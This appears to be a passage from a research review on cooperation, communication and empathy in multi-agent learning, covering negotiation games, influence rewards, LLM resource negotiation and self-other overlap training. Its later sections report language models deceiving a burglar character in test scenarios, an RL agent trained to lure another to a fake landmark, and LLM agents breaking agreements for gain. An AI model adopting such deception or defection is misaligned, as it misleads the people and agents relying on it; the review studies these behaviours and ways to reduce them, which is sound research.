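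Messages and actions are not completely separate. In Foerster and colleagues' network, both come from the same hidden layer, so the receiver's gradient also changes features that the sender uses to choose its actions. The method does not direct this side effect towards cooperation. The outputs of a single network can still learn from conflicting rewards, even if continuous communication turns the agents into "a single large network", as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) write in their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*.

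Like the total gradient, a differentiable channel changes who gets credit for the recorded rewards without changing the rewards themselves. It credits the sender's message for the receiver's success. In the bit game, a system with separate weights and a discrete channel would behave the same way if the designer trained the sender's message output on the receiver's reward.

These predictions for conflicting interests come from the mathematics. In the representative studies that Lazaridou and Baroni survey, agents share their reward. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) also uses a shared reward. It applies DIAL to a maze where a sender must find a working phone booth before it can tell a receiver which exit to take. Neither this study nor the one by Foerster and colleagues tests whether a differentiable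 channel keeps a sender honest when honesty lowers the sender's reward.

### Negotiation between selfish agents

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train agents to exchange messages when their interests conflict. Two agents divide a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has a value from 0 to 10 for each kind of item, hidden from the other agent. They take turns proposing a division, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns without agreeing, both get nothing.

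The researchers could open or close two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposal, which bound the proposer if the partner accepted it. The other carried strings of symbols that had no initial meaning and were not binding. A closed channel carried a fixed dummy symbol, so all versions used the same network. If the proposal channel was closed, an agent had to accept or continue without seeing the offer.

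The table gives the agents' joint reward as a fraction of the highest possible, averaged over 20 random seeds.

| Agents trained on | No channel | Symbols only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Sum of both rewards | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Symbols alone did not help selfish agents, whose messages mostly repeated a single symbol. When Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to recover these agents' hidden values from the messages, it was right 21 per cent of the time for one agent and 25 per cent for the other, against 20 per cent for a baseline without the messages. When agents were trained on the sum of their rewards, the second became the speaker and the first the listener, and the classifier was right 81 per cent of the time for the second agent but only 26 per cent for the first.

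A joint reward of 0.75 does not show that the agents cooperated, because the pair would earn about the same if one agent took everything. An item is worth 5 on average to a given agent and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more, so giving the whole pool to one agent captures roughly 73 per cent of the maximum. Cao and colleagues confirm that one of the selfish agents did take everything, and that which one did so varied at random.

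The summed reward raised the agents' score from 0.77 to 0.95 without any messages, and adding symbols raised it by only another 0.04. A simple rule could explain most of the first gain. If the proposer keeps the kinds of item it values above 5 and gives away the rest, the pair earns about 93 per cent of the maximum.

Cao and colleagues relate the selfish agents' failure to communicate to Crawford and Sobel's theorem, which they summarise as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. This overstates the theorem, which allows coarse messages when interests differ only slightly. The game's resemblance to the prisoner's dilemma is a better explanation. When the partner cannot see a proposal, its decision to accept cannot depend on what the proposal contains. Asking for everything is therefore the best choice whatever the agents have said, just as defecting is in the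 prisoner's dilemma. These rules gave selfish agents little reason to communicate, so the experiment does not show that such agents never learn to.

Visible proposals worked much better. Selfish agents that could see each other's offers divided the items fairly evenly, and each got more than half of the value it placed on the whole pool. Both compromised, with the first agent ending up 0.24 below its opening demand and the second 0.18 below, on a scale where 1 is everything. Opening the proposal channel left the individual rewards unchanged but amounted to a new bargaining rule, because an agent that sees a greedy offer can turn it down, and an accepted offer is enforceable.

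Training on the sum of rewards also left agents open to exploitation, as in other games. In another experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial. When the agents could communicate only through symbols, a selfish agent earned at least 97 per cent of its maximum reward with prosocial partners.

### Messages in Clean Up and Harvest

Cao and colleagues suspected that cheap talk might work better in repeated play, where an agent could punish a liar later. Clean Up and Harvest last long enough for such punishment. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents a discrete channel in both games. The agents had individual rewards and separate weights. At every step, each agent sent one symbol, which all the others received at the next step.

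In the plain version, the output that chose messages learned from the sender's own reward. In the other version, it also earned a reward for influence:

c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | m_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

For each listener, D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the listener's action probabilities after agent k's message differ from its average probabilities over all the messages k might have sent. The influence reward is the sum of these divergences. Suppose a listener goes left with probability 0.9 after one message and 0.1 after another, and k sends both equally often. The average probability is 0.5, so this listener adds about 0.37 to k's reward for either message. A listener that ignores the messages adds zero.

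In both games, groups with the influence reward learned faster and earned more in total for most of training. In Clean Up, the best setting put no weight on the sender's own reward when training the message output. Plain cheap talk did worse with the same networks, even though the games were long, so repetition alone did not make the channel as useful.

The influence reward changes the agents' reward as well as their architecture, so the comparison is not a case of implicit prosociality. However, the output that chose physical actions still learned only from the agent's own reward. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence must therefore help the listener, which would otherwise learn to ignore the messages. They also found that agents more influenced by messages tended to receive more reward.

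Garrido-Merchán's example of a judge and a prosecutor illustrates an exception to this argument. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor commits in advance to a test that always flags the guilty and also flags three sevenths of the innocent. A flagged defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts everyone who is flagged, which is 60 per cent of defendants. Without the test, the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70 per cent of the time. The prosecutor's messages therefore change 60 per cent of the verdicts but leave the judge's accuracy at 70 per cent.

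A message can help its listener without helping the group, as the example of reporting the last apples shows. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may not always lead to cooperation. Garrido-Merchán describes the reward as a way to steer training away from babbling, but adds that babbling remains an equilibrium. If no listener responds, no message has any influence, and the sender has nothing to learn from.

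Another comparison by Jaques and colleagues comes closer to testing architecture alone. They showed each agent what the others were doing, even when the others were out of view, without adding a message channel or an influence reward. This raised the group's total reward above that of standard agents, though not as far as the influence reward eventually did. The agents were trained on the same individual rewards as before, so the extra information was enough to improve results. The agents might have been less tempted to defect, but they could equally have found apples more efficiently.

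### Signals in populations that imitate

Song and colleagues studied cheap talk among 2,500 simulated agents that learn by imitation, without gradients. Each agent either signals cooperation or stays silent, then decides whether to give up a payoff of c so that its partner gains a larger payoff b. This decision can depend on the partner's signal, so there are eight possible strategies. Occasionally, an agent compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and tends to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour did better. With probability μ, it tries a random strategy instead, which Song and colleagues call exploration.

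On grids, small-world networks and random networks with about four neighbours per agent, cooperation peaked when the exploration rate μ was about one in a thousand. With less exploration, populations could stay stuck in defection. With much more exploration, new strategies appeared everywhere at once and broke up groups of cooperators before they could grow. At the highest rates, cooperation rose again towards 50 per cent, but only because agents were acting at random.

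At the best rate, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Agents that signalled and cooperated only with other signallers could invade a population of silent defectors. Once these signallers were common, unconditional cooperators spread too. Another type then exploited the unconditional cooperators by staying silent and defecting against anyone who signalled. Silent defectors eventually took over again, and the cycle restarted.

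Cheap talk did not sustain cooperation when any agent could meet any other. Imitation on a grid creates clusters of similar agents, so conditional cooperators mostly meet each other. In a fully mixed population, they lack this protection from agents that signal and then defect. In networks where a few agents have very many links, cooperation was nearly complete without exploration, and exploration reduced it.

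The model is also more favourable to honesty than ordinary cheap talk. Sending a signal is free, but every strategy incurs a "reasoning cost" unless it signals and always cooperates or stays silent and always defects. An agent that signals and then defects therefore incurs this cost, although conditional cooperators do too. Song and colleagues did not run the same populations without signals, so they did not measure how much signalling adds to cooperation. In the nearest comparison, a high reasoning cost drove out the conditional strategies and cooperation stayed low.

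### Language models that negotiate

Agents that learn a code from scratch must give the symbols a meaning while also deciding whether to believe them. Language models start with a shared language. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested whether talk helps such models divide resources.

Two agents draw on a common supply of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each has a budget and three private projects that turn particular mixtures of resources into reward. In each of four rounds, each agent can send up to five messages before both place their orders simultaneously. If their combined order for any resource exceeds the supply, both get nothing for that round.

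Yao and colleagues measured conflict with a compatibility ratio, the highest possible joint reward divided by the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole supply to itself. A ratio of 1.0 means both agents can get their best outcome together, and 0.5 means they can reach only half of that sum. Joint efficiency is the agents' joint reward as a percentage of the highest possible joint reward. Each cell below gives the result without talk, then with talk. The last column is the second column divided by the third.

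| Compatibility | Joint efficiency (%) | Rounds within supply (%) | Efficiency in those rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0 → 63.2 | 21.8 → 69.5 | 83 → 91 |
| 0.8 | 29.0 → 75.3 | 33.0 → 81.2 | 88 → 93 |
| 1.0 | 56.8 → 87.2 | 61.5 → 91.2 | 92 → 96 |

The instructions gave the agents no reason to care about each other. Each agent's goal was to "maximize your cumulative reward across all rounds", and an example of private reasoning in the prompt included a plan to bluff. The prompts with and without communication differed only in the steps needed for conversation, so adding a channel raised joint reward without changing the agents' individual goals.

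Most of the gain came from avoiding orders that exceeded the supply. In the most competitive condition, this effect of talk alone would have raised efficiency to about 57 per cent. The game is therefore closer to chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that expects its partner to take all the gold does better by ordering something else, so even a selfish agent can benefit from keeping an agreement on who takes what. The result does not show that talk prevents defection in games where defecting is always an agent's best choice.

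The agents still broke many agreements. Yao and colleagues used another language model as a judge and found abandoned agreements in 17 per cent of all rounds and 42 per cent of rounds where orders exceeded the supply. Some agents seemed to forget their own proposals, while others switched to a more profitable order after their partner had accepted. Forgetting may explain much of this, because an agent that causes an oversized order loses its own reward too. Yao and colleagues leave the task of separating such failures from rational defection to future work.

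In 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, showing each agent the other's projects in advance raised joint efficiency from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent but hardly changed the rate of abandoned agreements (14.8 and 13.8 per cent).

Using the same model for both agents did not help either. In the most competitive condition, pairs of GPT-5 mini reached 68.2 per cent efficiency and pairs of Claude 4.5 Sonnet 63.7 per cent, while mixed pairs of the two reached 79.8 per cent. The mixed pairs also exceeded the supply less often. Identical models may claim the same resources, much as agents with shared weights have difficulty taking different roles.

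Pretraining gives agents the vocabulary and probably some expectation that a speaker will do what it has announced. That expectation could matter a great deal in a stag hunt, where agents need to start above a threshold of trust. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment by Madmoun (2026) in which a one-word channel raised cooperation in the stag hunt from 0 to 48.3 per cent. Pretraining may also give agents a preference for fairness. Yao and colleagues' agents ordered equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and almost half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result.

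Yao and colleagues did not train their models on the game, so they could not observe whether these habits survive training on individual rewards. Piche and colleagues trained models on individual rewards in a coin negotiation, and the models ended up with greedy strategies even though they could send each other messages. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but a language model that keeps its promises before such training may not keep them afterwards.

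## Shared encoders and models of other agents

Agents that cannot exchange messages can still learn about one another by watching. An agent can interpret another's behaviour by reusing the mechanisms that produce its own. Simulation theory in cognitive science holds that people predict what others will do in this way, by imagining themselves in the same position.

Some researchers expect this kind of reuse to make artificial agents treat others better. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites brain studies in which people who had performed extreme acts of altruism showed more overlap between their responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits showed less overlap in response to pain. *Self-Other Overlap*, a post from the same project at AE Studio, also cites a link between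 overlap and prosocial behaviour in humans. These correlations don't establish whether overlap causes the altruism. That question is easier to examine in an artificial agent, because the designer knows what the training optimises.

| Design | What enters the network | What training optimises | Does another agent's welfare count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, separate policy heads | Each agent's own observation | Each agent's own reward | No |
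| Own policy used to model another agent | The observation, the agent's goal and a guess at the other's goal | The agent's own reward, and the accuracy of the guess | No |
| Own value function used to model another agent | The real state, and the same state with the agents' places swapped | A weighted sum of the agent's value and the other's estimated value | Yes, through the weight |
| Overlap training | Matched inputs about the agent and about another | Similar internal activity for both inputs, sometimes alongside the usual reward | Not directly |

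### The same prediction can help or exploit

Suppose agent A in the prisoner's dilemma predicts that B will cooperate with probability q. If A cooperates instead of defecting, its own expected payoff changes by −1 − q and B's changes by 4 − q. Now let A weigh the two payoffs as in reward exchange, with weight λ on B's payoff and 1 − λ on its own. The advantage of cooperating is

5λ − 1 − q

If A expects B to cooperate with probability q = 0.9, A's advantage from cooperating is −1.9 at λ = 0 and 0.6 at λ = 0.5. With the same prediction, A therefore exploits B in the first case and cooperates in the second. The advantage of cooperating falls as q rises, so predicting more cooperation from B makes defecting more attractive.

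Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, ran this comparison in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. Their agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience, instead of deep reinforcement learning. Each agent predicts its partner's next move and weighs the two expected payoffs as above, using a λ that the researchers fixed. Some agents also update a model of the partner after every round, which tracks how likely it is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates and how much weight it gives to others.

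| Agents paired with their own kind | λ | Detailed partner model | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0 | No | 0% |
| Self-interested, with model | 0 | Yes | 0% |
| Empathic | 0.6 | Yes | 95% |

Each result covers 100 rounds and 25 random seeds. The formula predicts the pattern, since cooperation never has the advantage at λ = 0 and always has it at λ = 0.6. The empathic agents did badly with self-interested partners, earning about 5 points less per round. They had a model of the partner that was exploiting them, but their fixed λ made them cooperate anyway.

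At an intermediate weight of λ = 0.4 for both agents, the detailed model did raise mutual cooperation, from 28.5 to 53.0 per cent, a larger effect than the word "modestly" in the paper's abstract suggests. Better prediction may not explain the whole increase, because agents with the detailed model also received a bonus for actions that would reveal more about the partner.

An agent that models its partner can also gain by cooperating if the partner reciprocates and the agent plans ahead. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating now and defecting next round earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. An agent that makes a new two-round plan every round will keep cooperating, even at λ = 0, because each new plan begins with cooperation. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations at λ = 0.3, looking two rounds ahead instead of one raised cooperation with tit-for-tat from 47 to 95 per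 cent. It slightly reduced cooperation between agents of the same kind, whose moves depended little on what the partner had just done.

### Sharing an encoder

Agents can share an encoder but keep separate policy heads, the layers that turn the encoder's features into action probabilities. Each agent's reward then trains its own head and helps train the shared encoder. This is weaker sharing than a fully shared policy, since the agents can respond differently to the same features.

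A minimal model shows what the encoder can do in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents A and B share a single feature z. A cooperates with probability σ(w_A · z) and B with probability σ(w_B · z), where σ is the logistic function. Both agents follow the own-action gradient. Because z starts at 0, each initially cooperates half the time.

If w_A = 1 and w_B = 3, both agents can defect more by lowering z. Each agent's training therefore speeds up the other's move towards defection.

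If w_B = −3 instead, B can defect more only if z rises, which makes A cooperate more. At first, B's updates to z are stronger than A's, and with small steps, A's probability of cooperating climbs to about 0.65. But A's head keeps learning from A's reward, so w_A falls and eventually turns negative, and A defects too. The temporary rise in cooperation comes from interference between the two agents' updates. A larger encoder with many features would make it easier for both agents to learn what they need without interfering.

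Weng and Lee blamed entangled features for the loss of cooperation on their grid, but their agents shared the whole network. None of the researchers cited in this section compared shared encoders with separate ones while keeping rewards individual and everything else the same. The prediction that a shared encoder leaves the incentive to defect intact is therefore based on the mathematics rather than a direct test.

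### An encoder with individual and collective heads

In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) give each agent its own network, in which three heads share one encoder. The encoder processes the agent's observation through three convolutional layers and one further layer. The first head chooses actions, the second predicts the agent's own return, and the third predicts the collective return, which is the average over all agents. The agents share their rewards during training so that each can learn to predict the collective return.

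Their method, FCGrad, calculates two policy gradients, g_ind for the individual return and g_col for the collective return. If the two broadly agree, the agent follows a weighted average. They conflict if their inner product is negative, meaning that a small step along one would lower the other objective. The agent then follows the gradient of whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that would harm the other. If the individual return is lower, the update is

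g = g_ind − (g_ind · g_col / |g_col|²) g_col

For example, if g_ind = (1, 0) and g_col = (−0.5, 1), the update is (0.8, 0.4). This improves the individual return and, for a small enough step, leaves the collective return unchanged.

The collective return enters the policy update directly, so FCGrad changes the objective as well as the architecture. Kim and Sycara also trained agents with three other update rules on the same two-value architecture. One uses the weighted average throughout. PCGrad removes the conflicting part from both gradients and averages the results, and AgA steers training towards stable points of the collective objective. The table gives the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns, where 0 means all agents received the same return.

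| Update rule | Coins | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

Agents with the same encoder and heads divided reward very differently depending on how the update combined the two objectives. The coefficient measures only equality, however, and agents can be equal while all doing badly. In Harvest, individually rewarded agents had poor returns but scored 0.136, which was more equal than agents trained on the weighted average. The experiments used modified games and four random seeds. In Coins, for instance, 15 out of 16 coins had one agent's colour, so that agent had to give up some of them for the returns to be equal.

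Kim and Sycara prove that FCGrad never lowers either return and that the two returns converge, given small steps and conflicts that keep recurring. The second proof also assumes that the update keeps some minimum length, an assumption that fails in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. There, if q is B's probability of cooperating, A's individual gradient is −1 − q and its collective gradient is (3 − 2q)/2, so the two always conflict. Because A's policy is a single probability, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, however many weights the network has. Removing the conflicting part leaves no update, and both agents stay at their starting probabilities. If A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.1, A keeps earning 0.41 and B 4.41.

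A small change to this design would help isolate the encoder's effect. The agent could keep both value heads but train its policy only on its individual return. The collective head would then influence behaviour only through its effect on the encoder's features. If this agent cooperated more than one without the collective head, the change in representations alone would have increased cooperation.

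### Using one's own policy to infer a goal

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed agents that use their own policy to infer what another agent wants. Each agent's network takes an observation, the acting agent's goal and the other agent's goal. The agent knows its own goal but has to guess the other's, so it uses the same weights, θ, in two ways:

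```
act:    my action probabilities = f(my view, my goal, guessed goal; θ)
infer:  partner's action probabilities = f(partner's view, guessed goal, my goal; θ)
        change the guess to make the partner's observed action more likely
learn:  after the game, update θ from my own reward
```

In Self Other-Modeling (SOM), the inference step changes only the agent's guess of its partner's goal. The gradient flows back through the network to the goal input, and the step usually repeats ten times after each of the partner's moves. SOM works best if the partner would act as the agent would with the same goal.

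The researchers compared SOM with an agent that had no model of its partner and with two that learned to predict the partner's actions without inferring a goal. In a fully cooperative game, two agents collected coins of three colours. Each agent was assigned a different colour and knew only its own, and both lost reward if either collected the third colour. SOM agents learned to favour their partner's colour over the third and earned more reward than any of the three alternatives. The agents that predicted actions were correct about half the time, but did not learn to distinguish their partner's colour from the third.

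In an adversarial game, each agent needed ingredients for its own recipe, but the recipes overlapped and there were only enough ingredients for one agent to succeed. SOM agents won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against the same three alternatives, which won about 15 to 20 per cent. An agent told the opponent's true goal beat SOM by a large margin.

SOM helped an agent work with a partner when both had the same reward, and helped it defeat an opponent when their rewards conflicted. In both games, the agent reused its own policy to model the other agent. A third game, in which one agent had to hold a door open for the other, was also fully cooperative. Raileanu and colleagues did not test a social dilemma. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a better guess at the partner's goal would give an agent no reason to cooperate.

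### Valuing the other agent's position

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, went a step further by making an agent act on its estimate of another's welfare. Their agent first learns ordinary action values, Q, from its own reward. To judge how well the other agent is doing, it constructs a state in which the two have swapped places and applies Q to that state. A second network, Q_emp, chooses the agent's actions. The training targets are

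- for Q: y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- for Q_emp: β y + (1 − β) γ max Q(s̃′, a′)

Here s̃′ is the next state with the places swapped, and β is a selfishness weight. When β = 1, the second target is the same as the first and the agent is an ordinary Q-learner. When β is below 1, the objective directly includes the other agent's estimated future value, much as in reward exchange. The environment's reward stays the same, but the agent no longer trains its behaviour on that reward alone.

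In one test, a robot shared a room with a randomly moving cat. The robot earned 1 point for each step it stayed functional. When the two collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other, and a harmed cat left the room. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which also removed the only danger to themselves. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. The robot had learned from its own experience which positions were dangerous, and β determined whether it also kept the cat out of those positions.

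In the other test, a robot and a human collected batteries. An agent's first battery was worth 1 point, its second 0.9, and so on. A robot with four batteries would gain 0.6 from a fifth, while a human with none would gain 1. The robot took fewer batteries as β fell, and the division was most equal at β = 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer than the human.

The estimate depends on the other agent being like the robot. For instance, it assumes that the human would collect batteries as skilfully as the robot, although the simulated human moved at random. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall, which a cat would not enjoy. They programmed the place-swapping by hand and gave the robot access to the cat's position even when the cat was out of view. Each result is an average of only five runs. The other agents never learned, so the experiments do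 not show whether a learning partner would exploit a less selfish robot.

A later method, *EMOTE* (2023), infers the other agent's rewards from its behaviour. It then trains the learning agent on a "sympathetic reward", a weighted sum of its own reward and the inferred one, so the other agent's welfare is again part of the objective.

### Training representations to overlap

Carauleanu and colleagues tried to reduce deception by training a network to process inputs about itself and inputs about another agent similarly. They ran the network on both inputs and added the mean squared difference between its internal activations to the training loss. Because of this added term, the method is not purely architectural, but the term contains no estimate of anyone's welfare.

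Their reinforcement learning test had two agents and two landmarks, a goal and a fake. The blue agent knew which was which, and the red agent did not, so it tended to follow blue. Blue earned extra reward when red was close to the fake landmark, where red would become trapped. MADDPG training with this reward taught blue to lead red there before going to the goal. Carauleanu and colleagues then trained the deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes with the same reward and the added loss

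SOO loss = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline)

A_self is blue's activity when red is out of view, and A_other is its activity for the same observation with red inserted nearby. The second term keeps blue's velocity close to that of the original deceptive agent, to preserve blue's abilities. In tests with eight random seeds, blue's behaviour nevertheless became closer to that of an agent trained without the incentive to deceive.

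Behaviour thus improved even though the reward for deception remained. However, the loss trains blue to act the same way whether or not red is nearby, and so to ignore red. Ignoring red is enough to look honest in this game, because blue then goes straight to the goal and red can follow. In a stag hunt, an agent has to notice its partner to know when to wait or attack, so the same loss could make cooperation harder.

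Another of their results may also have a simpler explanation. Average overlap distinguished the deceptive agent from the honest one with 100 per cent accuracy when they measured at least 500 episodes per seed, but only the deceptive agent had to react to red. An agent that reacted to red to help red might also have had low overlap.

The language model experiments used a different kind of pair. One prompt told the model that it wanted to steal an item and asked which room it would suggest to itself. The matching prompt replaced the model with a burglar called Bob. After training the models on such pairs, the researchers tested whether they would send Bob to the room with a cheap item so that they could keep an expensive one. "Treasure Hunt" and "Escape Room" were new scenarios, in which all three models deceived Bob at least 98 per cent of the time before training. The figures are percentages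 of deceptive answers, and those for the trained models are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Before | With a request to be honest | After training | Treasure Hunt, after | Escape Room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

Deception fell sharply in the main scenario, and in the two larger models it also fell in the new scenarios. Mistral's deception rate hardly changed in Treasure Hunt. The conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives different figures for Mistral, a fall from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent. No independent replication seems to be available.

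It is unclear whether greater overlap caused the honesty. In Gemma, the average difference across one type of layer stayed at 0.527 while deception fell from 100 to 9.4 per cent. The researchers then looked at the attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67. The training pairs may have taught the model only to answer Bob's question as it would answer its own, by naming the room with the item. Testing the model in a scenario where the honest or helpful answer differs from what it would choose for itself would distinguish this habit from concern for Bob.

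Many tasks depend on distinguishing self from other. For example, an assistant that books a patient's appointment should not treat the patient's symptoms as its own. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledged this concern and tested whether the models could still report where Bob believed an object was. Two models remained fully accurate, and the largest model's accuracy fell to 95.2 per cent. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) also objects that the method is "primarily intuition-driven" and works only if the designer correctly identifies which activity represents self and which represents other.

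The reward for deception could also undo the effect. In the landmark game, blue still earned more by trapping red, and only the added loss discouraged it from reacting to red's presence. If training continued without that loss, the reward would again favour distinguishing the two situations. Carauleanu and colleagues leave it to future work to test the method against agents that conceal their intentions for long periods.
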